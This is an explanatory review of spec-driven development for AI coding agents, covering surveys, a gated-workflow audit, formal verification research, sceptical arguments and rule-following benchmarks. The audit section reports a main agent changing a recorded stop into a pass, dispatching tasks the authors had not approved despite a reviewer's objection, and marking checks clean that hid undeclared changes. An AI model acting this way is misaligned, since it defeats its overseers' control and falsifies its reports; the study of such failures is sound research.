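Some students put little thought into their specifications. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) found 27 prompts in eight student projects that asked an agent to write a specification. The median prompt was 120 words long, and the shortest was "you can write the spec". The students or their agents edited only 12% of the specifications after coding began.

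Upkeep in the professional sample is harder to judge. Of all the files, 81.5% had only one recorded commit, or saved change, but many of these were OpenSpec's archived records of past changes, which nobody is supposed to revise. Among the OpenSpec files meant to stay current, 47.4% had a single commit, so people or agents had revised just over half at least once. The counts exclude edits made before a file was moved, and an unrevised file may still be accurate.

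Interviewees reported that code and specification diverged in two ways. Sometimes the agent doesn't follow the specification, for example by making a login session expire after 60 minutes when the specification says 30. Other times the specification is out of date, as when the team later decides on 60 minutes and nobody updates the file. A check can detect the mismatch in either case, but a person has to decide which number is right.

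Most interviewees thought that specifications made agents more reliable, although they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. They had also volunteered, so they probably liked the method more than most developers do. One team that compared the method with direct prompting reported on Reddit that it took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. The team couldn't prove that the code had improved.

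Some said that drafting helped because the agent's version showed them what they had not yet decided. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from this, and less from the agent having a document to follow. They propose a test in which developers write a specification and the researchers withhold it from the agent. If the results were just as good without it, any habit that makes people think before they delegate might help as much with less effort.

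### An audit of a gated workflow

A stricter procedure might prevent some of this laxity. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) audited one they had designed for Claude Code. The user must approve each document before the next stage begins, and a reviewing agent checks the document against a fixed list of defects. During coding, a main agent gives each task to a new helper agent, with a list of the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the main agent compares the project folder with an earlier inventory and is supposed to stop if it finds a change that no task had declared.

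The audit covered nine pieces of work in seven projects, including a numerical solver, a video-analysis program, two book revisions and the paper itself. The agents completed every task in five of the nine pieces, and 288 of 581 planned tasks overall. Some work was interrupted, and some was still in progress.

In the four projects with surviving review reports, the first review found at least one problem serious enough to block progress in 15 of 20 documents, including all four specifications. Common problems were technical claims without evidence and subjective acceptance criteria. Nobody checked whether these were real defects, and the reviewing agent seldom reported a document as clean.

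The main agent flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from file-synchronisation software, three from changes the main agent had made, mostly at the authors' request, and one from a test command. Only one came from a helper agent exceeding its task. The main agent stopped work in four of the 11 cases. In another, it recorded a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script failed because it edited the wrong line.

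Approval gates did not always prevent unapproved work either. When the main agent asked whether to replace the figures in a book chapter, the authors answered ambiguously, telling it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them. The main agent edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes without asking the authors, who later ordered it to reverse the replacement.

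The study can't show that the workflow keeps agents within bounds, even though 247 checks produced only eleven flags. It had no comparison without the controls, and Abdo and Brom judged the main agent by records the agent kept itself. They also found undeclared changes in checks that it had marked as clean. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users. They had Claude Code carry out the analysis, and no second person checked its coding of the cases.

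The record shows more clearly where the procedure failed. Helper agents mostly kept to their file lists, though one rewrote code it hadn't been asked to change. The main agent had to decide whether a rule applied to its own work, and it usually chose to continue. Almost all of the controls were instructions to a model. Abdo and Brom suggest having ordinary software run the checks and enforce the stops instead, but they have not yet tried this.

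## The case for specifications a machine can check

Ordinary software can run a check and enforce a stop only if someone has written the rule in a form it can evaluate. It can evaluate a test with an input and an expected output, but not an instruction like "Leave repeat customers out." In March 2026, Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that reliable AI-written code depends on translating what people want into a form software can check, which he calls intent formalization.

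He starts by claiming that people no longer read most of the code. Early AI coding tools suggested a line or a short block at a time, and the developer read each suggestion before accepting it. Agents now write, test and repair whole features while the developer supervises, and in "vibe coding" the developer may never look at the code. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026), a report on a roundtable discussion, describes the same trend and calls manual review an unreliable safeguard.

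Lahiri slightly overstates the case in concluding that formal specifications are the only check that can keep up with the code agents produce, since agents can also review each other's work. But two reviewing agents may interpret the same prose differently, whereas an automatic check normally gives the same result every time it runs on the same code.

Tools for checking programs against specifications have existed for decades, but they have had little to check because writing specifications takes so much skill and effort. Lahiri hopes language models will now draft them. He doesn't ask developers to formalise everything. A small script may need only a few tests where an agent is most likely to misread the request, while software that moves money might justify a full proof.

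### Four levels of specification

The simplest specification for a function that sorts a list of numbers is a test, which gives one input and the output the function should produce. For example, [3,1,2] must become [1,2,3].

A code contract states a condition that must hold for every input. For the sorting function, it could require that each number in the result be no larger than the next, and that the result contain the same numbers as the input. Marron (2026), in *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling*, notes that people often write the first requirement and forget the second. Both are postconditions, which are conditions on what a function returns. A contract can also include preconditions, which limit what the function may receive. In Marron's example, a payment function requires an amount above zero and no higher than $100. This would block a payment outside that range, whether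 it came from a typing error or from an agent tricked by an attacker. Developers can write contracts in the program's own language, such as Python or Java, so the program can check them as it runs.

A logical contract expresses such conditions in a language designed for proof, such as Dafny or Verus, an extension of the programming language Rust. In Dafny, the first half of the sorting contract looks like this:

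`ensures forall a, b :: 0 <= a < b < |output| ==> output[a] <= output[b]`

In words, the number at any position in the output is no larger than the number at any later position. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the code meets this condition for every possible list.

At the last level, the specification is complete enough for a tool to generate the program from it. This requires a domain-specific language, a small language for one kind of task. The language 3D, for example, describes data formats. The header of a TCP message includes a series of options, each starting with a byte that gives its kind. A few lines of 3D can state that the kind must be 0, 1 or 2, that kinds 0 and 1 carry nothing further, and that kind 2 carries a length and a two-byte number. The tool EverParse turns these lines into C code that accepts only options of that form.

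| Level | When the check happens | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Test | When developers run it, on chosen inputs | The code is right for those inputs |
| Code contract | Whenever the function runs | The condition held on that run |
| Logical contract | Before the program runs | The condition holds for every permitted input |
| Domain-specific language | When the tool generates the code | The code does what the specification describes |

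Lahiri regards the levels as complementary. Tests can expose a bad postcondition, for example, and good postconditions give a verifier something to prove.

### Testing, runtime checks and proof

Suppose the sorting function loses a number whenever the list has more than 1,000 entries. Tests on short lists will pass. A contract that the program evaluates while running will catch the fault the first time it sorts a long list, but that may be months after release, and each evaluation takes some computing time. A verifier cannot prove the contract, so the developer learns before release that something is wrong.

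Some tools give a partial proof. Marron describes one called Sundew, which either finds an input that breaks the contract or proves that no small input does. It relies on the assumption that small inputs can trigger nearly all errors, though they would not trigger the fault in the sorting function.

A proof covers only what the specification states, so a program can satisfy an incomplete specification and still be wrong. A failed proof is also hard to interpret, because the code may be wrong, the specification may be wrong, or the verifier may have failed to find a proof that exists.

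### Early evidence that models can write specifications

Much of Lahiri's evidence comes from studies he co-wrote, several of which used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, models that OpenAI has since replaced several times. The studies show that the idea worked in principle, but their success rates are out of date.

The best-known result concerns postconditions. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and an open model, StarChat, on 525 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects that includes the faulty code, the repaired code and tests for each bug. The models wrote postconditions from the comments describing each affected function, either alone or with the faulty code. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed all the tests on the repaired version and failed at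 least one on the faulty version.

One function was supposed to wrap text at a given width, but it made every line after the first too long. GPT-4 used only the comments to write a postcondition that no line may exceed the width, and that postcondition caught the bug.

Across both models and both kinds of prompt, the postconditions caught 64 of the 525 bugs, or about one in eight. GPT-4 caught 47, or 9%, in its best single setting. The researchers had the repaired code and could use it to discard bad postconditions, which a developer looking for an unknown bug could not do. In GPT-4's best setting, about a third of its postconditions compiled but rejected the repaired code, and the developer would have had to sort those false alarms from the real ones.

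Correctness also traded off against usefulness. On 164 short Python problems, 77% of GPT-4's postconditions were correct when the prompt asked for simple ones, but the correct ones detected only about half of the faulty programs on average. When the prompt didn't ask for simplicity, 63% were correct and those detected 85%. In a sample of the simple postconditions, the most common kind only checked the type of the result, for instance that it was a whole number, and this kind was also the weakest.

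A class invariant covers more than a postcondition because it must hold before and after every public operation on a data structure. In a list where each item points to the next and the previous one, for example, going forward one step and then back must lead to the same item. Lahiri argues that one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions, which would leave people far less to review.

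In *ClassInvGen*, Sun, Agashe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write invariants for nine standard data structures, along with tests to weed out the wrong ones. The researchers then introduced small faults into the code. The invariants caught 118 of the 1,057 faults that the existing unit tests missed. In a harder trial, the system produced 56 invariants for a complex part of Z3, a widely used program for solving logical problems. One of Z3's main authors judged 11 distinct invariants correct and useful, including two that its developers had already written. Most of the others were repeats or were correct but of little use, and two were wrong.

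In *VeriStruct*, a later system (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model started from existing Rust code and a set of tests, and added logical contracts and proof hints. Verus then verified 128 of 129 functions. The verifier also had to prove that the tests would pass, which helped exclude contracts too weak to be meaningful. Because the model started from finished code, the result doesn't show that a model can turn a vague request into the right contract.

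### Verified parsers for 20 network formats

*3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to that because it starts from prose. Its goal is safer parsers, the programs that read incoming data. Attackers often exploit mistakes in parsers, and the standards that define internet formats are long documents in English. Microsoft engineers had already described many formats by hand in the 3D language, but one such effort took 18 months.

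In 3DGen, one GPT-4 agent reads the standard and explains it to another, which writes the 3D specification. A third agent runs the tools. If the specification has a syntax error or misclassifies a test message, the error goes back to the agents, and they try again. Once the specification passes, EverParse generates C code and a proof that the code matches it.

3DGen produced specifications that passed all the tests for 9 of 20 formats. The test labels came from Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, and most of the 11 failures arose because Wireshark accepted messages that the standard forbids. After two of the researchers corrected the labels by hand, 3DGen had a passing specification for all 20 formats.

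EverParse's proof connects the code to the 3D specification, but nothing proves that the specification matches the English standard. Fakhoury and colleagues could check this for seven formats by comparing 3DGen's specifications with ones that experts had written. The comparison revealed mistakes in three of the experts' specifications, which the maintainers then fixed. It also showed that 3DGen had left out necessary conditions for TCP and IPv4, even though its specifications passed every test. With better tests, 3DGen recovered the missing IPv4 conditions.

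### What newer models can do

Two 2026 studies, from partly overlapping teams in China, tested later models and reported low scores that need careful reading.

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models descriptions of 164 short programming problems, each with a correct program, and asked them to write specifications in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. A specification passed if it was proved to accept the known correct outputs and there was no proof that it accepted a wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model, succeeded on 28% of the problems, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded on about 15%.

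However, a model also had to write the proofs, and it often failed. Only 30% of specifications written by human experts passed the part of Yang and colleagues' test that required accepting correct outputs. Gemini's specifications scored nearly as well, so the test measures proof-writing as much as the quality of specifications. Syntax was a clearer weakness, as 22% of Gemini's specifications and 40% of Claude's were not valid Rocq.

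A specification matters most when the code is wrong, and the second study tested that case. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them incorrect. They gave GPT-5.5 and two other models the contest problem and the program, without saying whether the program was correct, and had them write a logical contract. A correct program should pass verification against a faithful contract, and an incorrect one should fail.

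GPT-5.5's contracts passed on 25% of the correct programs. When the model was given only the code, without a description of the problem, the figure rose to 37%, because contracts that mirrored the code were easier to prove. For the incorrect programs, Wang and colleagues could confirm that the contract was faithful in only 26% of cases. They couldn't classify another third, often because the contracts were too complex for their method, so the true share of faithful contracts may be higher.

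An incorrect program passed in 33 cases, and in 27 of those the contract reproduced the program's bug. A correct program was about seven times as likely to pass as an incorrect one, so a pass is useful evidence but far from a guarantee. A rival method, in which a model reasons through the program in plain language, better predicted whether the code met the requirement.

Current models may do better than these results, because Yang and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning. The copied bugs still show a weakness in any method that derives a specification from the code. If the specification only describes what the program already does, the check will approve the program's mistakes.

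Program size is another obstacle. *FM-Agent* (2026) looked for bugs in four systems that coding agents had built, including a C compiler and an operating system, each with 11,000 to 143,000 lines of code. It used natural-language specifications, on the grounds that writing accurate formal ones by hand would be infeasible at that scale. This gives up the mechanical proof central to Lahiri's proposal.

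### Verifying code from a plain-language request

The full path from a request to verified code needs a formal statement that its user can read. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, designed one for Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers remotely. Their system, Astrogator, is meant to work as follows:

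1. The user describes the task in ordinary English.
2. A language model translates the description into a formal query, which still looks like English, such as "install zsh; set default shell for user="dev" to zsh".
3. The user confirms that the query matches what they want.
4. A language model writes the Ansible program.
5. The verifier checks the program against the query and lists any choices that the query left open.

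Facts the user may not know, such as the name of a software package on a particular operating system, come from a database that experts maintain.

Councilman and colleagues assume that the user's description is a good one and that the query captures it, so every program the user would accept also satisfies the query. In Lahiri's terms, the query is sound. They say explicitly that the verifier can prove only that a program satisfies the query. Only the user can decide whether the program is acceptable, because people leave things out of their descriptions. Somebody who asks for a new file, for example, may not mention who should own it.

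They tested only the last step. They wrote the queries for 21 tasks themselves and had six models, including GPT-4, generate 1,260 programs from the English descriptions. They judged the programs mainly by running them and found only 27% correct. The verifier accepted 83% of the correct programs and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones, so 80% of the programs it accepted were correct.

Of the 70 incorrect programs the verifier accepted, 49 came from a single task, copying a file from one place to another. The user meant both places to be on the remote machine, but the programs took the file from the machine running Ansible. The verifier accepted them because the result would be right if that machine happened to hold an identical file. It listed this assumption, but nobody read the list during the experiment. An attentive user might have caught the mistake, but the experiment didn't test how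 many users would, whether a model can write the query reliably, or whether users would notice if the model got a query wrong.

### Goals that are hard to formalise

Lahiri acknowledges that most results so far concern small, self-contained functions, such as a sorting function that takes a list, returns a list and does nothing else. Much real software is not so self-contained.

Many programs do several things at once. Two customers may order the last item in a shop at the same moment, and each order may be valid on its own although the shop can't fulfil both. A postcondition on a single order would miss this. Languages such as TLA+ describe the states a system can be in and the steps between them, so that a tool can search the possible sequences for bugs. *Specula* (2026) cites a test in which coding agents wrote TLA+ models that reproduced known bugs in five real systems. But it reports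 that agents often oversimplify concurrency and fall back on textbook rules where a system's designers deliberately chose something else. The tool can't find a bug in a sequence of events that the TLA+ model leaves out.

A specification can also miss side effects. A payment function could transfer the right amount and also send the customer's account details to a stranger, and a condition on the amount would not detect the leak. Marron therefore puts permissions in the specification. His payment function may access only the payer's account, and it may exceed the spending limit only if a tamper-proof log shows that the user approved this payment. How strictly these permissions are enforced depends on the software that runs the function. Marron admits that the finished specification would still let the function make the same payment twice.

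Most programming consists of changing existing software. "Add caching" means "make this faster and leave everything else as it was", but nobody has written down what "everything else" includes. Existing tests record part of it, and an agent can infer more from the code, documentation and bug reports. But the inferred specification may preserve an old bug, and *Skills for the future software profession* warns that it can drift from the code as the code changes. Lahiri lists this as an open problem.

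Some goals, such as "make it pleasant to use", can be only partly formalised. A team can require that every page load within a second and every button work from the keyboard, but an app could meet all such conditions and still be irritating. Lahiri's proposal still holds, because a partial specification can be worth having. People are also fairly good at judging the parts of this goal that are hard to formalise. Anyone who uses an irritating app for five minutes will notice, whereas a sorting function could lose one number in a thousand for years without anyone noticing.

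## The case that specifications only move the problem

Every proposal to put a specification between the request and the code depends on somebody getting the specification right. Sceptics think this is about as hard as getting the program right. They argue that a short specification leaves many choices to the agent, and a specification that settles every choice is itself a program.

### Dijkstra on programming in prose

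This view is much older than language models. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) addressed people who disliked instructing computers in a formal notation. They wanted to give orders in ordinary English or Dutch, to shift work from the person to the machine.

Dijkstra replied that the two sides do not divide a fixed amount of work. Communicating also takes work, and changing the language they use can increase the load on both. Text in a formal notation must obey only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude a great deal of nonsense that ordinary language allows. He thought the "naturalness" of ordinary language amounted to the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". As evidence, he cited the history of mathematics. He said it got stuck in Greece because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and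 advanced once people such as Descartes and Leibniz designed symbols for it.

He also suspected that machines programmed in our native tongues would be as hard to build as to use. Companies have since built them, as Brooker (2025) points out in *On the success of 'natural language programming'*. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, accepts that prose is ambiguous but argues that nearly all programs already start from it. Customers say what they want, and programmers apply common sense and ask questions, such as whether "average" means the mean or the median. This is a good defence of prose as the start of a conversation, but it is weaker when an agent carries out a prose document without asking anything.

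Dijkstra favoured formal notation, so his essay is not an argument against machine-checkable specifications. *The Specification Spectrum* raises a similar objection to those, arguing that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often much harder and longer to write than the application itself.

### When a specification turns into code

In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, Gonzalez (2026) applies Dijkstra's argument to coding agents. She argues that anyone who makes a specification precise enough to reliably produce a working program will end up writing code, or English so structured that it resembles code. Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI program for managing coding agents. Users can have an agent build Symphony from a published specification, which lists the fields of a database record, gives a formula for the delay before each retry, and describes the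 start-up procedure in something very close to a programming language.

The shop's voucher list shows the effect on a small scale. The corrected rule took 21 words: when a customer number appears more than once in last month's orders, the system shall leave it out of the list. A database query for the same thing is about half as long:

`SELECT customer FROM orders_last_month GROUP BY customer HAVING COUNT(*) = 1`

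The English rule is easier for the shop's owner to read, but it took no less precision to write.

Gonzalez also asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell from the specification. The result had several bugs, and after Claude fixed them, the program still made no progress on a sample task, creating an empty repository. This was a single attempt in a less common language, so it is weak evidence of how often agents fail. The specification was only a sixth as long as OpenAI's own version of the program, and Gonzalez argues that it would have to be longer to be reliable.

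More detail might not be enough, though. She notes that most programs that read the data format YAML don't fully conform to its specification, even though it is extremely detailed and has a set of official tests. Here programmers failed to meet written requirements, which is a different problem from vagueness.

Other comparisons of specification and code length give mixed results. *The Spec Driven Development Triangle* (Breunig, 2026) describes whenwords, a software library that Breunig published without code, as only a specification and tests for turning timestamps into phrases such as "five hours ago". According to *Coding is over. But the specs still need to be written*, the specification and tests were about 500 lines each, and Claude turned them into 250 lines of Python. Monperrus, by contrast, got a working coding agent from a 926-word specification. A specification can be short if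 the model can already write that kind of program well, or if the user doesn't mind how the model fills the gaps.

Programmers have met this problem before with UML, a standard notation for diagrams of software designs. In *A Blast from the Past*, Tornhill recalls drawing UML diagrams early in his career that gave colleagues a useful overview. Tool vendors then extended the notation so that a computer could generate the whole program from the diagrams, which became too bloated for people to understand. Tornhill expects the same of specifications that replace code, because each written requirement brings tens of unstated design requirements with it.

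Gonzalez also argues that writing a specification improves software when it makes people think hard, but that companies now adopt specifications to deliver faster. She expects people in a hurry to produce documents that look like specifications but prove inadequate when read closely. Most of the developers whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed only partly read the specifications their agents had drafted, which gives her argument some support.

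### Learning from results

People often find out what they want by seeing something they don't want. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) quotes the programmer Kent Beck, who finds it bizarre to write the whole specification first, as if "you aren't going to learn anything during implementation".

*On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, a 1982 paper, describes two ways in which building a program changes its specification. First, the available technology may impose a limit. If programmers store a growing collection of data in a fixed-size block of memory, for instance, the specification has to allow for a maximum size. Second, programmers may find an improvement while building the program. If they reuse an existing pattern-matching routine for an editor's search command, they may discover that it can handle wildcards and add them to the specification.

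Breunig had a similar experience with whenwords. Users sent in corrections, pointing out for example that a test contradicted the specification's rounding rule. He concludes that writing the code improves the specification, and he built a tool, Plumb, to capture the improvements. Each time a programmer saves a change, Plumb lists the decisions that the programmer and the agent have made since the last save, asks for approval, and updates the specification. He calls it a proof of concept and has not tested it on large projects.

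Brooker (2026) answers Beck's objection in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*. He agrees that software requirements are always incomplete and often contradictory. In his version of the method, people revise the specification repeatedly, and agents change the code to match. Beck's objection therefore applies mainly to teams that try to finish the specification before they build anything.

But a developer who works without a specification also learns from each result and refines the next request. The comparison then depends on whether developers learn more for their effort from drafting a specification or a prototype. Berry and Wing (1984) noticed that specifying before implementing and prototyping before implementing both succeed, and that with either method the final program is the second time somebody thinks carefully about the problem. They suggested that this might matter more than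 anything else about either method. When an agent can produce a prototype in minutes, prototyping may be the easier way to think carefully about the problem the first time.

### Situations that no document covers

A specification remains finite however often people revise it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructing an AI system with writing a contract. Suppose a buyer promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. The deal looks complete, but the parties don't intend the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

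Economists and lawyers have long held that complete contracts are usually impossible. People cannot imagine every circumstance, it costs too much to write down those they can, and some conditions are too vague or too well hidden for a court to verify. Leaving gaps can even be the best choice if the parties expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate.

Law and custom fill the gaps in agreements between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can fill gaps in its specifications in a similar way. If they are right, even a careful specification relies on the AI's judgement, which supporters of training for intent want to improve.

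OpenAI's Model Spec is long and carefully written, but it still contains many gaps and conflicts. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other. Five OpenAI models responded, and three AI judges assessed samples of the responses against the Spec. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five models. A majority of the judges faulted all five responses in 9.7% of the cases where the models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where the models disagreed least. The researchers traced such cases to contradictions and ambiguous wording in the Spec.

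The requests were designed to cause conflict, and OpenAI has since revised both the Spec and its models, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use today. The stronger evidence is that any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time on whether a response complied, although they were given the same document.

### The arithmetic of the detour

A little arithmetic shows when these difficulties outweigh the benefits. Let *d* be the probability that an agent meets the person's intent when it works directly from the request. If it works from a specification, two things have to go right. Let *a* be the probability that the specification captures the intent, so that any result meeting it would satisfy the person, and *b* the probability that the agent meets such a specification. The detour then succeeds with a probability of roughly *a* × *b*, and it helps when

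*a* × *b* > *d*

Suppose *d* = 0.80. If *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.90, going through a specification succeeds with probability 0.855, which is better than working directly. If *a* is only 0.85, the probability falls to 0.765, which is worse than working directly, even though each step on its own is more reliable. With *b* at 0.90, *a* must exceed about 0.89 for the specification to help.

Because *a* cannot be more than 1, using a specification cannot help unless *b* exceeds *d*. If better models raised *d* to 0.90 and *b* stayed where it was, even a perfect specification would only match the result without one. But better models would probably raise *b* as well.

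The formula rests on several assumptions:

- A result either meets the intent or fails. A misplaced button counts the same as a deleted database.
- The figures describe the same agent on the same tasks, and *b* covers only specifications that capture the intent. If researchers measured *b* across all specifications, and the same hard tasks caused both kinds of error, multiplying would understate how often the detour succeeds.
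- A specification that fails to capture the intent never leads to the right result.
- Nobody reviews anything, and writing the specification costs nothing.

The third assumption is the least realistic. Suppose that the agent gets the right result in a share *c* of the cases where the specification falls short. The overall success rate with a specification is then *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × *c*. In the losing example, a *c* of about a quarter is enough to match the success rate without a specification. An agent could well manage that if most of the faulty specifications only leave something out, because it can fill the gap as it would have done without a specification. It is less likely to succeed if the specification states the wrong requirement, because an agent that follows it faithfully will build the wrong thing.

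Review also changes the result. If a reviewer corrects a share *r* of the faulty specifications, *a* rises to *a* + (1 − *a*) × *r*. The table starts from the losing example and assumes reviewers correct half of the errors they look for.

| Review | Direct request | With a specification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.765 |
| Of the specification | 0.80 | 0.833 |
| Of the specification, then of the code against it | 0.80 | 0.879 |
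| Of the finished result only | 0.90 | 0.883 |

If reviewers corrected just over a quarter of the faulty specifications, using a specification would work as well as making a direct request without review. But in a fair comparison, the direct request would be reviewed too. In this example, checking the finished result of a direct request works better than all three kinds of review used with a specification. Reviewing a specification is the better use of a person's time only if mistakes are easier or quicker to find there than in the finished work.

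### Choices that can stay open

Gonzalez's argument is strongest if a specification has to determine the whole program. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* argues that it usually doesn't. A specification describes a set of acceptable programs, and code is one member of that set. Someone who asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometres might get a phone app when they wanted a website. Adding "a textbox on a website" excludes the app but leaves open how the page shows the answer and whether a mile is 1.6 or 1.609 kilometres. If the person would be happy with any reasonable program that fits the description, the specification is sufficient.

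Programmers deliberately leave some choices open in specifications. Course notes from MIT describe specifications that let the programmer choose among several permitted outputs for the same input. The contract for a sorting function similarly leaves the choice of method open. Its two conditions describe the right result for every sorting program, however long or clever the code.

*The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (Di Santi, 2026) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification behave alike. Di Santi had GPT-5.6 Luna write ten programs from a specification for pricing orders and ten from one for deciding who may access what, without seeing any earlier program. Each of the 20 programs was tested on over 1,000 cases and passed them all.

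The experiment measures whether the programs met the specifications, so it concerns *b*. It doesn't address *a*, because it doesn't test whether the specifications captured what anybody wanted. It also had only ten runs. If a quarter of such programs failed, ten in a row would still pass about 6% of the time. Gonzalez could cite the pricing specification as evidence for her side, since it contains the discount table, the tax formula and the rounding rule. But the specification leaves the structure of the code open, which saves real work if nobody will read the code.

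Knowing which choices matter is the harder part for the user. The shop's programmer would have cared about cancelled orders but never thought of them. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* also excludes bad-faith programs, such as a converter that secretly mines cryptocurrency, so its argument too relies on whoever writes the program having some good sense.

### How much detail is worth its cost

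If some choices deserve a rule and others don't, the best specification will usually lie between a one-line request and a complete description. Eisele, in *Dispatches from O'Reilly*, makes this argument by comparing the total effort each requires. A vague request is quick to write but leads to rounds of checking and correction, while a full specification takes a lot of work at the start. He argues that for most work by agents, the total is lowest somewhere in the middle, though he offers this as a practitioner's judgement, without measurements.

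The same reasoning applies to a single rule. Suppose a rule takes five minutes to write and check. If the agent has a 10% chance of mishandling cancelled orders, and fixing the mistake after the mailing would take two hours, the rule saves 12 minutes on average and is worth writing. If the agent has a 20% chance of giving a column the wrong heading, which takes three minutes to fix, a rule saves well under a minute, so it isn't worth writing. This calculation only works for problems that somebody has thought of, so it doesn't fully answer the sceptics' point about unforeseen situations.

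Eisele expects the best level of detail to vary with the work:

- For a small, well-defined task, a goal, a few examples, some non-goals and clear acceptance criteria are often enough.
- Predictable work, such as moving data between systems, deserves more detail and automatic tests, because its rules are easy to state and check.
- Exploratory work needs less. There he would state what must not happen and which decisions a person must make, and leave the outcome open.
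- Chains of agents need more, because each agent treats the previous one's output as correct. If each of three handovers preserves the intent 90% of the time, all three do so only about 73% of the time.

Too much detail can also make the agent less reliable. Eisele notes that models do worse as their input grows, and that an agent may try to follow both an old plan and the code that replaced it. He therefore recommends deleting most of the design once the code and tests exist, and keeping the parts that code expresses badly, such as business reasons, non-goals and safety limits.

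## How often coding agents break clear instructions in tests

Writing a rule down helps only if the agent follows it. In the sceptics' arithmetic, a specification can improve the result only if *b*, the chance that an agent meets it, is higher than the agent's chance of success without one. Several benchmarks from 2026 give an idea of how high *b* is by giving coding agents tasks with clear rules and checking each rule separately.

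Most coding benchmarks check only whether the finished program works. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that fix the same bug and pass the same tests. The developer also asked them to keep the public interface unchanged, demonstrate the bug before fixing it, add a new test and report the commands they ran. Only one agent does all of this, but an ordinary benchmark would score the two equally.

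Before 2026, researchers scored compliance with individual rules, though mostly in short exchanges. AGENTIF, a 2025 benchmark, extended this method to agents. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AGENTIF has 707 instructions, each a single request with about 12 constraints. Developers usually add and change requirements as they work, and newer benchmarks try to reflect this.

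Test results come in two forms: the share of individual rules the agent kept, and strict compliance, which is the share of turns or tasks in which it kept every rule. An agent that breaks one rule in ten on every task keeps 90% of the rules but has a strict compliance of zero.

| | Huang and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Harness-IF | MTAC-IFBench | ANCHOR |
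| Tasks | 60 coding tasks | 100 projects of about 7 turns | 358 tasks from 23 real projects |
| Rules scored together | 10 to 27 per task | About 13 per turn | About 8 per task |
| Models | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Single rules kept, worst to best | 72.1% to 85.9% | 60.6% to 80.4% | 32.4% to 70.1% |
| Best strict compliance | Not reported | 12.7% of turns | 19.0% of tasks |

The columns can't be compared directly because the tests use different rules. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of the rules in Harness-IF, while its successor, Opus 4.8, followed 70.1% in ANCHOR.

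Agents often broke rules while producing working code. Opus 4.8 completed 43.6% of the ANCHOR tasks but kept every rule in only 19.0%, so in at least 24.6% of all tasks it delivered a working solution but broke a rule. In MTAC-IFBench, 98% of the projects that Claude Opus 4.6 built could run, and they had 90% of the required functions, but the model kept every rule in only 8.7% of turns.

### Rules that go against a model's habits

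Huang and colleagues drew their rules from a library of 642, which they based partly on instruction files in public software projects. Each model attempted every task three times, and the runs produced verdicts on 256 rules. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 85.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 83.1%.

These figures include rules that the models would have followed without being told. On rules that oppose the models' defaults, scores fell to between 66.1% and 78.6%, and every model scored lower than it did overall. One such rule prohibited an extra documentation file. The task lent itself to some explanation, and two agents wrote the file despite the rule.

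The lower figure is the better guide for someone deciding whether to write a rule. Comparing it with the overall score understates the difference, because rules that oppose the defaults account for just over half of the verdicts and pull the overall score down. The average gap between these rules and the remaining rules is about 12 percentage points, compared with 5.8 between these rules and the overall score. Opus 4.7 followed 78.6% of the rules that opposed the defaults and roughly 94% of the others.

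The default is not always clear. Huang and colleagues reran tasks without a rule and labelled the rule if at least five of nine models behaved the same way. Only 44% of the verdicts on rules that oppose the defaults rely on labels from these runs. Most of the others rely on the researchers' earlier judgement, and some labels have no recorded origin. But doubtful labels probably don't explain the gap, since it grew from 5.8 to 11.8 points when the researchers used only rules labelled from these runs.

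### When instructions conflict

Huang and colleagues found that when two rules contradict each other, agents tend to follow rules in system prompts, instruction files and user messages over those in tool and skill descriptions. They tested four pairs of style rules and swapped the locations of the two rules between runs, so that a rule's content could not determine which one the agent followed.

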